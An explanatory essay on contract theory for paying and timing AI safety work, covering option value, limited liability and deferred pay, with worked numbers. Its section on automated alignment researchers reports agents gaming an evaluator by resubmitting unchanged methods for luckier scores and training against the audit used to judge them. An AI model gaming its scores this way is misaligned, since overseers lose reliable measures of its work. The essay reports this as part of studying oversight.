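# Contracts for AI safety work when its value depends on uncertain future capabilities

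## What would such a contract buy, and why is it hard to write?

In a contract for AI safety work, a regulator or a funder, such as a foundation or a government grant programme, gets an AI lab to do research, run tests or build safeguards that lower the chance or the size of harm from the lab's models. Economists call the regulator or funder the principal, because it wants the work done, and the lab the agent, because it does the work. Contract theory is the study of which payments and penalties will get an agent to do what a principal wants when the two have different interests and know different things.

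Safety work is hard to buy because nobody knows at signing how much it will be worth. For example, a method for catching sabotage by AI systems that run a lab's research protects a great deal if labs soon hand most of their research to such systems, but little if they never do. Safety productivity, the protection that a unit of safety work yields, therefore depends on capabilities that do not exist yet. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured safety productivity in units of hazard, although a regulator has to write its rules before the answer is known.

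The lab, meanwhile, can delay the work, sometimes for good reason. Keeping a choice open is valuable while information is still coming in (economists call this option value), and money spent on a danger that never arrives can't be recovered. But the principal wants the protection in place before the danger arrives, and there may not be much time for that. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The principal is therefore bargaining over when the work will be done as much as over the work itself.

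### Regulators and funders

The law lets a regulator fine a lab that misses a deadline, or refuse permission to release a model, whether or not the lab agrees. A funder can only offer money, so it has to satisfy what economists call the participation constraint, which means the lab must be no worse off signing than refusing. If a foundation offers 8 million dollars for tests that cost the lab 10 million, the lab will refuse.

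The lab's cost is more than salaries, because safety research runs on the same chips that serve customers and train stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is about this competition for compute. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A funder that wants a month of such a lab's cluster has to match what customers would have paid for it, or what the lab thinks a better model is worth. Either amount can be far more than the research budget suggests.

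*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) ranks contracts between publication and law. A lab can publish on its own, a contract gives an outsider the power to stop, and a law secures that power. The paper adds that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and became binding by statute only later. A contract binds the labs that sign it, while a law also binds labs that would rather not sign. Even a regulator is constrained, though, because a lab that finds the rules too costly can withdraw a product or leave the market.

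### What the principal cannot see, prove or collect

Hidden action, also called moral hazard, is effort that the principal cannot observe. For example, a lab can report three months of adversarial testing when it ran only three weeks.

The natural remedy is to pay for results instead of effort, but *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) shows when this fails. In its model, the principal pays the agent a share of the reward from the agent's work, and pays nothing if a harmful side effect occurs. The agent can take a costly step that rules out the side effect, or skip it and face a probability α that the side effect occurs. Skipping the step saves its cost but puts the payment at risk. Because the payment can't exceed the whole reward R, the expected loss is at most αR. When αR is smaller than the cost of the step, no share is large enough to make the step worthwhile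 for the agent. If the step costs 10 and the largest expected reward is 1,000, the scheme fails for any side effect with a probability below one in a hundred. This theorem applies to payments proportional to the reward, without inspections. It matters for AI because many of the harms in question are ones a lab can reasonably expect not to see in any given year.

Hidden information is a separate problem. A lab may do what it promised and still know things the principal does not. Its staff see test scores months before a release and can tell sooner than any ministry whether a dangerous capability is close.

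Even facts that both sides know may be unusable in a contract, because a payment or penalty can depend only on what is verifiable, meaning that someone could prove it to a court or an arbiter. A regulator's experts may visit a lab and become quite sure that it rushed its testing, yet have no evidence to show a judge. Safety research is especially hard to verify. Outsiders can detect and count compute, as Gan notes, and cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, and legitimate safety research can also advance capability. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to superintelligence alignment, over four years. Enforcing a pledge like that would first require settling which jobs on the cluster count toward it.

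A contract is incentive-compatible when the lab benefits most by doing what the principal intends. For example, a bonus for finishing a set of tests by March is incentive-compatible if the lab earns more by finishing them in March than by finishing them in June or faking them.

A lab's rent is whatever it earns above the least it would have accepted. If tests cost a lab 6 million dollars and it persuades the funder that they cost 10 million, it keeps 4 million purely because it knows its costs better than the funder does. A lab can also earn a rent from being free to wait, because a funder who wants the work now may have to pay the lab to give up that option.

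Limited liability caps what a lab can be made to pay, at a level set by its assets or by law. A lab with $5 billion that does $50 billion of damage pays $5 billion. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) is a theoretical model of contracts for experiments with uncertain results. In one of its examples, the cap keeps the agent's loss after a harmful launch below its share of the damage, and the principal bears the rest. Insurance could in principle raise the cap, but Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

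### The safety work that pays for itself

None of this would matter much if labs did all their safety work for profit, but they do only some of it for that reason. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service chatbots. The chatbots lower the agencies' operating costs but occasionally do something harmful, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancellation. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the paper assumes that the provider does not.

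The provider moves first and chooses how much safety training data to collect. It then haggles with each firm over the access fee, each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, and the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety data, b is the penalty for an undertrained model, β is the speed at which errors fall as data grow, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The firm keeps adding data until the next example saves less than its price λ. If the provider has not already gone further, that happens at

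N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where A is the sensitivity of the firm's profit to its costs. Profit does buy safety here, and it buys more when accidents are expensive or data are cheap.

Rivalry between the firms pushes in the same direction. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its competitors, which is a gain to the firm and mostly a transfer for the industry. With ten firms and products halfway along Tsoy's scale from unrelated to identical, the formulas give each firm four times the incentive to cut accident costs that it would have if all of them maximised their joint profit. (More rivals also mean thinner profits, so tougher competition can lower the total level of safety even while each firm does more than its industry would like.)

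The provider collects too little data. Its data make every firm's chatbot safer, but it earns only the fee, and bargaining over the fee leaves part of the gain with the firms. Suppose the fee is a flat subscription, the provider has half the bargaining power, and its data carry over to the firms' tasks only in proportion to the square root of their quantity. Then, as long as the firms are still adding data of their own, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each bargains separately with the provider.

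In Tsoy's model, a regulator can raise safety with a minimum standard if it is stricter than what the firms would choose anyway. Fines for accidents work by raising b, and subsidies work by lowering the price of data. But a very strict standard reduces the provider's profit, and past some point the provider exits, so the participation constraint limits the regulator too.

These propositions describe a stylised market with perfect enforcement and a single round of investment, so the model does not cover delay. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and confines the results to lower-impact errors. This exclusion matters greatly here. Everyday errors happen often, in public and under the firm's own name, so the firm suffers the consequences. A catastrophe may never happen. If it does, most of the damage will fall on people who never bought anything from the lab, and it may be impossible to prove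 who caused it. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), without significant changes to liability, developers are unlikely to be liable for various harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, because causation is so hard to attribute.

Reputation only partly fills the gap. Anthropic told prospective investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). A lab that spends money on preventing such an incident shares the benefit with its rivals and stays exposed to their carelessness. Labs seeking profit will therefore probably pay to make chatbots accurate and polite, but will pay much less reliably for research on controlling systems that nobody has built yet. A principal would need a contract to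 get that research done.

Labs are not pure profit-maximisers, which complicates such a contract. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect a majority of the board. The duty to balance these interests does not require any particular amount of testing, but it may mean that a lab would accept less than its full cost or do part of the work unpaid. A funder that cannot tell which part the lab would do unpaid may end up paying for it.

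### An example with numbers

The timing problem fits into a small example. The numbers are invented.

In a simple example, safety work costs the lab $10 million, whether it is done today or later. Nobody knows today whether coming capabilities will be dangerous, and the chance that they will be is one half. Everyone finds out later. If the capabilities are dangerous and the lab has done no safety work, the public suffers $30 million in harm. Early work prevents all of that harm. Late work leaves 40 percent of it in expectation, or $12 million, for instance because it fails four times in ten. If the capabilities turn out to be harmless, the work was unnecessary.

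| What the lab does | If capabilities prove dangerous | If they prove harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Works today | Cost 10, no harm | Cost 10, no harm |
| Waits, then works only if there is danger | Cost 10, expected harm 12 | No cost, no harm |
| Never works | No cost, harm 30 | No cost, no harm |

The lab bears the cost and the public bears the harm, unless a law or a contract shifts one of them. The example assumes that late work protects less. Gan gives this some support by arguing that safety knowledge acquired early protects against more of the hazard still to come. But Gan also allows that later research may be more productive, since researchers will have better models to study. The example doesn't account for this possibility, and its 40 percent figure is only illustrative.

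### The case in which a simple contract is enough

If a court could check whether and when the lab did the work and whether the capabilities were dangerous, and if the lab could pay any sum, the contract would be short. The principal would add up cost and expected harm for each row of the table, choose the row with the lowest total, and write it into the contract with a date. A regulator would set a fine above 10 for failing to do the work on time, and the lab would comply because complying is cheaper. A funder would pay 10 on proof that the work is complete, which just satisfies the participation constraint and leaves the lab no rent. The lab would do the same work at the same time whether it or the funder paid.

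The principal could even leave the plan out of the contract and charge the lab for whatever harm occurs. The lab would then weigh the 10 against the possible 30 as the public would, and choose the right date without anyone inspecting its research. But this would work only if the lab had 30 to pay and a court could trace the harm back to it.

Both versions also depend on commitment, the ability to bind oneself now to a rule one may later want to change. The regulator must not waive the fine at the deadline, and the lab must not renegotiate after seeing how capabilities turned out.

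Each difficulty with a real contract comes from dropping one of these assumptions. A lab worth less than 30 cannot pay for the full harm. A lab that already knows where capabilities are heading may prefer not to disclose it. Courts have no agreed way to tell thorough safety research from a report that is merely long, and both governments and labs change their minds.

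## When is it right to put off safety work?

A contract that brings safety work forward is worth having only if doing the work early is better than doing it late, which isn't always true. To see when it is, we can ignore the conflict between the lab and the public and consider a single planner who both pays for the work and suffers the harm. The planner wants to minimize the sum of the work's cost and the harm.

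### What waiting is worth

Economists developed the theory of waiting separately in two fields. In environmental economics, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and Claude Henry (1974) studied land that an owner can build on now or later but can never restore. In the economics of the firm, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty covered factories whose cost the owner can't recover. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories have the same mathematical form.

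An owner who builds today has to live with the building. An owner who holds off learns what the untouched land is worth and then picks the better use. The gain from choosing after learning instead of before is

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve]),

where "build" and "preserve" are the later benefits of each use, and E is the average over possible futures. The option value is never negative, because an owner who has learned something can still do what an ignorant owner would have done. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk either. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, nevertheless put in the averages and decided at once.

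Waiting has option value only when the future is uncertain, the step being put off is hard to reverse and, as the OECD stresses, the planner can learn more in the meantime.

The effect can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, considered a firm that can pay a fixed cost at any time for a project whose value drifts at random. They proved that the firm should invest only when the project's value reaches ε/(ε − 1) times its cost, where ε solves

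ρ = ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε.

Here ρ is the interest rate, α the expected growth of the project's value and σ² its variance. With an interest rate of 2 percent a year, a variance of 0.02 and no expected growth, ε is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

Safety work is like such a project, because a lab can't recover its cost either. But McDonald and Siegel also let the project's value drop suddenly to zero, as when a rival's invention makes a product useless. The yearly chance of that drop acts like an addition to the interest rate. A 10 percent chance lowers the required multiple from 2 to about 1.3. Safety work can lose its value in the same way, because protection against a catastrophe is useless once the catastrophe has happened.

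### Harm that nobody can reverse

In the land model, building can't be reversed, so the option value favours leaving the land alone. Arrow and Fisher's original article, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict building to some extent. In AI, the equivalent of building might be publishing a model's weights, which a lab can't take back. The same theory can therefore support delaying a dangerous release as well as delaying expensive safety work.

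Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. Money spent on prevention can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but some damage is permanent, which favours acting. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, so it can recommend acting too early or too late.

A small change in the facts can reverse the answer. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a policy that costs $2 billion and ends the emission of a pollutant. Each ton in the environment does an expected $20 of damage a year, and after ten years everyone will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy's benefits exceed its costs by $0.5 billion, so it should be adopted now. But waiting ten years saves $1.330 billion in expected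 policy costs and adds $1.243 billion in damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollutant decays by 1 percent a year instead of 2, the damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and adopting the policy now is better.

According to the economist Sims, sunk costs often have the larger of the two effects in environmental policy. This may not hold for AI, where the worst harms could be permanent and much larger than the cost of research.

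### Solving the example

In the previous section's example, the work costs $10 million and there is an even chance of $30 million in harm, 40 percent of which remains after late work. The expected totals, in millions of dollars, are:

- early work: 10
- late work, only if there is danger: ½ × (10 + 12) = 11
- no work: ½ × 30 = 15

Early work is best, but only by $1 million on average. Waiting saves the planner $10 million if the capabilities prove harmless and adds $12 million in harm if they prove dangerous. The two outcomes are equally likely, so waiting saves an average of $5 million and adds an average of $6 million in harm.

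Waiting still has an option value here. A planner who puts off the work and then learns nothing would do best never to do it, at an expected cost of 15. Learning whether there is danger lowers that cost to 11, so the information is worth 4 to a planner who has waited. Waiting still isn't the right choice, because a positive option value doesn't account for the cost of delay.

Let C be the cost of the work, H the harm, p the chance of danger and m the share of harm that remains after late work. Early work costs less than late work when

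m > (C/H) × (1 − p)/p.

With the example's numbers the threshold is one third. If late work would leave more than a third of the harm, the planner should start now. The threshold falls quickly as danger becomes more likely:

| Chance of danger | Early work is best if late work leaves more than |
|---|---|
| 40% | 50% of the harm |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 90% | 4% |

When the chance of danger is below one third, early work is never the best choice, because the expected harm is less than the $10 million the work costs.

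Less obviously, waiting can become the better choice when a catastrophe is rarer but more severe. Suppose the danger is half as likely and twice as bad, with a one in four chance of $60 million in harm. Expected harm without any work is still $15 million, but late work now costs an average of only ¼ × (10 + 24) = $8.5 million, so waiting is better. Pindyck's pollution model shows the same effect. When the possible damage per ton is $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the average is the same, but the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million because paying early would be a bigger mistake in the good outcome.

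This argument for waiting depends on the assumption that a warning always comes before the harm. If a warning might not come, a planner who waits sometimes suffers the full $60 million in harm. In the rare-catastrophe version, early work is again the better choice if the chance of a timely warning is below about 77 percent. Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate them, which is a reason to doubt that warnings will be that reliable.

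### What gets better with time

Late work may also be cheaper or better targeted than early work. In the example, if late work cost 8 instead of 10, the planner would be indifferent between starting now and waiting. If late work cost 1, waiting would be right unless more than 63 percent of the harm remained after it.

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that early safety work can be poorly aimed, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade on the safety of self-improving AI and then find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years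 away. Twelve of those years have passed, and this argument for waiting weakens as the danger gets closer.

A more recent version defers some of the work until the dangerous system exists. Bostrom (2026) models when to develop superintelligence, judging outcomes by their effects on particular people rather than by the number of future people. For many settings of his models, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Researchers could use the pause to study the system instead of guessing what it will be like. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A plan that saves the work for the pause also fails if the pause never happens.

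### Automated alignment researchers

The best recent evidence that safety research is getting cheaper comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic.

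For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from a separate evaluator. It could also see what the other agents had tried. The score combined three to five public tests so that a method had to improve all of them. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on test data, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

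For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also did better on almost every comparison in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

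An agent still costs only about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Excluding the cost of the training chips, running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day. If all safety work became this much cheaper, the case for deferring it would be much stronger.

The agents in the study had tests to optimise against, so the results may not extend to research whose success is hard to judge, which the study doesn't cover. A fault that nobody has noticed has no test. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on faults that appear only during days of autonomous work, because each experiment would take much longer. A contract about unforeseen capabilities would most need to cover these kinds of problem. The agents also need supervision, since monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents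 resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance.

### Does early work carry over?

The example assumes that early work prevents all of the harm, even though researchers do it before they have seen the dangerous capability. If early work prevented less than about 93 percent of the harm, and nobody improved it later, its $1 million advantage would disappear.

Chen and colleagues provide some direct evidence that methods developed on smaller models can work on larger ones. They applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had worked on, and the gains persisted, although the researchers had to apply the training recipe afresh to each larger model. These models were still small by frontier-lab standards, and a bigger model doesn't necessarily have new kinds of capability. The study also didn't test whether the improvements survive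 extensive further training on other tasks.

A second experiment was closer to a lab's real situation. An agent built on the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could only create training data, and its best attempt used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the agent had been optimising for that same audit, so the score may overstate how much safer the model became.

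The study also gives indirect evidence that older ideas keep their value. Nearly all of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on an approach published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the review of earlier research from a sycophancy run, the agents achieved 20.7 percent of the possible improvement, down from 29.4 percent. They ran each condition only once, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the view that cheap late research depends partly on earlier research. Tests keep their value less well than ideas because, as Chen and colleagues note, benchmarks need to be adapted as models become more capable and the old tasks become easy.

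Estimates of how quickly safety research in general goes out of date are largely guesswork. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that it loses 3 percent of its value a year, within a range of 1 to 20 percent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) After ten years, about three quarters of the value is left at the 3 percent rate, and about a seventh at the 20 percent rate.

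### Work that can't be rushed

Some research takes a long time however much money is available. Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before starting the next. If a defence needs several discoveries in sequence, doubling the staff in the final year won't halve the time. Ord was less sure of this effect than of his others, and pointed out that examples from business suggest lead times of a couple of years at most, but that could be all the time there is.

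Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that planners can't always postpone work without loss, even when the work would be useful only if powerful AI is still a long way off. For example, an AI safety community in China would probably take a long time to develop.

Under Cook and Corlouer's assumptions, a last-minute rush could produce much less research for the same money. In their model, a year's research grows with that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending yields only about 23 percent more research. Ignoring interest and obsolescence, a funder who spreads a budget evenly over ten years gets about five times as much research as one who spends it all in the last year. The exponent is a guess, but even at 0.6, the top of their range, spreading the money yields about two and a half times as much.

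Cook and Corlouer's full model estimates how much of its capital a funder should spend each year to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive. It earns a return on money it keeps, and can spend money on research or on influence over the companies developing AI, both of which lose value over time. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. Actual spending at the time was at most 3 percent. The highest figure applies when AGI is likely by about 2030 and making it safe is hard. If safety is just as hard but the median arrival date is 2050, the figure drops to about 5 percent.

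These scenarios are only roughly calibrated. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, "sometimes no more." It also leaves out most research funded by others and treats the pace of AI as independent of safety spending. The essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, which it says isn't correct. In that model, the best spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even if AGI is expected soon. Both models favour faster spending when timelines are shorter, but they offer little guidance on how much faster.

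Cook and Corlouer added a "fire alarm" to their model, a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend some of its remaining money. With their inputs, adding it meant the best plan was to spend more beforehand, although one might expect the funder to save more for that period.

### Starting small

A planner can do a small part of the work now and decide on the rest later. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) analyses a similar choice for companies considering AI, which can deploy a system now, wait for better ones, or run a small pilot before deciding. In his model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. Tewari is a venture investor writing about business software and doesn't directly address safety research, but the same reasoning applies.

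In the example, suppose a $1 million trial today would teach the lab enough to halve the harm that late work leaves, from 40 to 20 percent. The expected total is then 1 + ½ × (10 + 6) = $9 million, less than the $10 million for full early work or the $11 million for waiting without a trial. A trial could also reveal whether the danger is real. If it did so immediately, the planner would pay for the full work only half the time, and could spend up to $5 million on the trial without exceeding the cost of full early work.

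The best things to fund early are those that will be useful whichever danger appears. Ord recommends starting with general-purpose resources such as skills, money and influence, and leaving most specialised research until the risks are clearer. Winter and Bullock's draft essay *Radical Optionality* applies similar reasoning to governments. It recommends hiring experts and setting up reporting channels now, while holding back detailed rules until the need for them is clear. For a lab, the equivalents would be evaluation tools, staff who know how to use them and tests for faults that researchers can already describe.

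Such preparation is useful only if someone follows it up. In the example, a lab that runs the $1 million trial must still spend $10 million if the capabilities prove dangerous. If it doesn't, the public suffers the full $30 million in harm, and the expected total, including the trial, rises from $9 million to $16 million.

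## What does limited liability do to a lab's timing?

The planner in these calculations pays for the safety work and suffers the harm. A real lab pays for the work, but it pays for the harm only if a court orders it to, and then only up to the money it has. This cap on liability makes a lab do less safety work than the public would want, and it can also make it do the right work too late.

### The judgment-proof problem

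Lawyers call someone who can't pay a court's award "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how this affects precautions. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm H. Society wants the firm to choose the x that minimizes

x + p(x)H,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm has to pay for any harm it causes. But if its assets A are smaller than H, and it cares only about its average costs, it minimizes x + p(x)A instead. A firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident exactly like a $30,000 one. Shavell proved that a firm with very few assets takes no care at all, and that care rises with assets after that.

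The ceiling also makes dangerous activities look cheaper than they are. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, because the utility can lose only its $100 million. A lab deciding whether to release a model has the same incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that studies of environmental liability strongly support this effect.

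### How the ceiling delays the work

Shavell's model has only one period, so it doesn't cover when a firm takes care. The running example does. There, the work costs $10 million and late work leaves 40 percent of the harm. Suppose the lab is liable for whatever harm occurs, but can pay only up to its assets A. Its expected costs are then 10 for early work, ½ × (10 + 0.4A) for late work and ½A for no work. In millions of dollars:

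| Lab's assets | Early work | Late work | No work | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 7.4 | 6 | Nothing |
| 20 | 10 | 9 | 10 | Waits, then works if there is danger |
| 30 | 10 | 11 | 15 | Works early |

The lab works early if it has at least $25 million. Between $16.7 million and $25 million it defers the work, and below $16.7 million it does none. Early work is best for society in all three cases.

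The numbers are invented, but the pattern is more general. A lab whose assets are smaller than the harm follows the planner's rule from the previous section with A in place of H. It works early only if

A > (C/m) × (1 − p)/p,

where C is the cost of the work, p the chance of danger and m the share of harm that late work leaves. Once danger is certain, it works late only if A > C/(1 − m). There is room between these two thresholds only when p and m add up to less than one. If danger is likelier than that, or late work is worse, a lab with shrinking assets goes straight from early work to none.

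Raising the damages doesn't help. If the court doubles the award from $30 million to $60 million, the lab with $20 million still loses $20 million, so it still waits.

A negligence rule can do better than strict liability because a firm that took proper care owes nothing. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 50 to 35 percent. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the firm 15 percent of its assets on average, so the firm needs about $67 million before it will pay for it. Under negligence, the safeguard removes the firm's liability, so the firm needs only $20 million. Shavell proved that, in general, firms under a negligence rule take efficient care once their assets reach a threshold that is smaller than the harm.

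But the court also has to decide how early a careful lab would have acted. In the running example, if late work counts as proper care, a lab that waits owes nothing for the harm that remains. Waiting then costs $5 million on average, compared with $10 million for early work, so even the richest lab waits.

The thresholds of $16.7 million and $25 million are calculated with A as what the lab has left after paying for the work. If the lab instead pays the $10 million out of A, it defers whenever A is between $10 million and $35 million. When late work fails, the lab has already spent part of the money the victims could have collected, so the victims have in effect paid for some of the work. Early work gets no such subsidy here because it leaves no victims.

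### How much could an AI lab pay?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes from July 2025 figures that a sudden $20 billion liability would be very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could plausibly bankrupt many of the leading AI startups. OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown much larger, so a liability of that size is probably less likely to bankrupt them now.

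A high valuation doesn't guarantee that victims can collect, though. Much of a startup's value is in its software, brand and staff, and the staff can leave. An accident large enough to produce a huge award could also drive away investors and customers. The A that matters for the lab's incentives is what a court could still collect after the accident, which may be far below the company's market value the day before.

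The article doubts that this is the industry's main problem. It speculates that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. The judgment-proof model assumes that a firm cares only about the money it has today, but founders also care about future profits, reputation and winning. This is only an intuition, but it suggests that making labs richer won't by itself get the work done on time.

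A lab with plenty of money may also escape payment. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes injurers who can't pay from injurers whom the law never reaches. Higher damages can help with the second problem. If victims could prove the lab's responsibility only half the time, a lab facing a $30 million award would expect to pay $15 million after an accident, and would do nothing. Doubling the award restores the incentive to work early, if the lab has $60 million.

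If a harm would leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case, no multiple of damages is large enough, and the lab's assets don't matter. Any remedy for that kind of harm has to burden the lab before the harm occurs.

### Paying a lab that has nothing to lose

Limited liability also makes safety work more expensive to buy, because a principal who can't punish a lab for harm has to reward it when no harm occurs.

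Suppose a funder wants the work from a lab with no assets, and nobody outside the lab can see whether or when the lab does it. The funder promises to pay $W million if no harm occurs. A lab that works early spends $10 million and always collects the payment. A lab that defers spends $5 million on average and collects the payment 80% of the time. Working early is at least as profitable for the lab only if 0.2W is at least 5, so the funder has to offer $25 million. The lab must have $25 million at stake, as it did under liability, but now the funder provides it. Since the work costs $10 million, the lab earns a rent of $15 million.

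The funder would then be paying $25 million to prevent $15 million in expected harm, so it would do better to buy nothing. A principal may therefore give up efficient work to avoid paying the rent.

*Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990) is the classic treatment of contracts with limited liability. When the agent doesn't mind risk and neither side can lose more than it put in, the best contract is a "live or die" contract, which gives the agent nothing after a poor result and everything after a good one, because a good result is the strongest evidence of effort.

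The same principle can reduce the rent in the example if an arbiter can confirm that the capabilities were dangerous. The funder can then pay the $25 million only when there was danger and no harm followed. It pays half as often, so its average payment falls to $12.5 million and the rent falls to $2.5 million. The lab still earns this rent because it is free to wait.

But this may lead the funder to choose delay as well. A smaller reward of $16.7 million, paid under the same conditions, gets the lab to do late work for an average payment of $5 million. With the remaining $6 million in expected harm, the total is $11 million, which is less than the $12.5 million for early work. Society would still prefer early work, at $10 million, because the rent the funder pays goes to the lab and isn't lost to society as a whole.

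### Deferred pay and a smaller lab

Most precautions against rare accidents have to continue for years, and a lab can neglect them at any time. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) works out the best contract for this situation. In the model, an agent with no money of its own runs a profitable project that occasionally causes a large loss, such as an oil spill, which the principal bears. The agent's effort, which the principal can't observe, makes losses rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

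Let B be what the agent gains per month, per unit of project size, by neglecting precautions, and let Δλ be the resulting rise in the monthly rate of accidents. For a project of size X, each accident must then cost the agent at least

X × B/Δλ

in future earnings. Otherwise neglect pays. The agent can't lose earnings it doesn't expect to have, so the contract must keep at least this much at stake.

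For example, suppose a lab saves $2 million a month by neglecting precautions, which adds one percentage point to the monthly chance of a serious accident. To deter neglect, an accident must cost the lab $200 million. If the lab expects $320 million in future pay, an accident reduces that to $120 million. The lab then has too little left to lose for the same penalty to be possible again, so the principal has to shrink the project to 60 percent of its size. Neglect then saves only $1.2 million a month, and the threat of losing $120 million is enough to deter it.

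In the contract that Biais and colleagues derived, the agent begins on probation without pay. Its promised earnings grow as long as no loss occurs. After a long enough period without losses, the project may expand, and the agent starts to receive money only later. A loss stops the payments, and further losses can stop the expansion. Downsizing is the last resort because it destroys a profitable activity.

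An AI lab could scale down by using fewer chips to train models, serving fewer customers or withdrawing AI agents from some of its own research. Outsiders can count chips, as Gan notes, so a limit on compute may be easier to enforce than a promise to be careful. But the theorem assumes that profits, damage and the temptation to neglect precautions all shrink in proportion to size. A lab that halves its chips can still do great damage with one dangerous model, and it can't take back weights it has already published. The theorem also assumes that both sides keep to the contract, even when shrinking the project hurts them both.

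The rarer the accidents, the more future earnings a lab must have at stake. If neglect raised the monthly chance of catastrophe by only one in ten thousand, the lab would need $20 billion in future earnings to lose. Downsizing after an accident is useless if the first accident leaves nobody to enforce the contract. Deferred pay still has some effect in that case, because the catastrophe would end the lab's future earnings without anyone having to enforce the loss. The principal could therefore limit a lab's size from the start to what its future earnings can support.

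### Compulsory insurance

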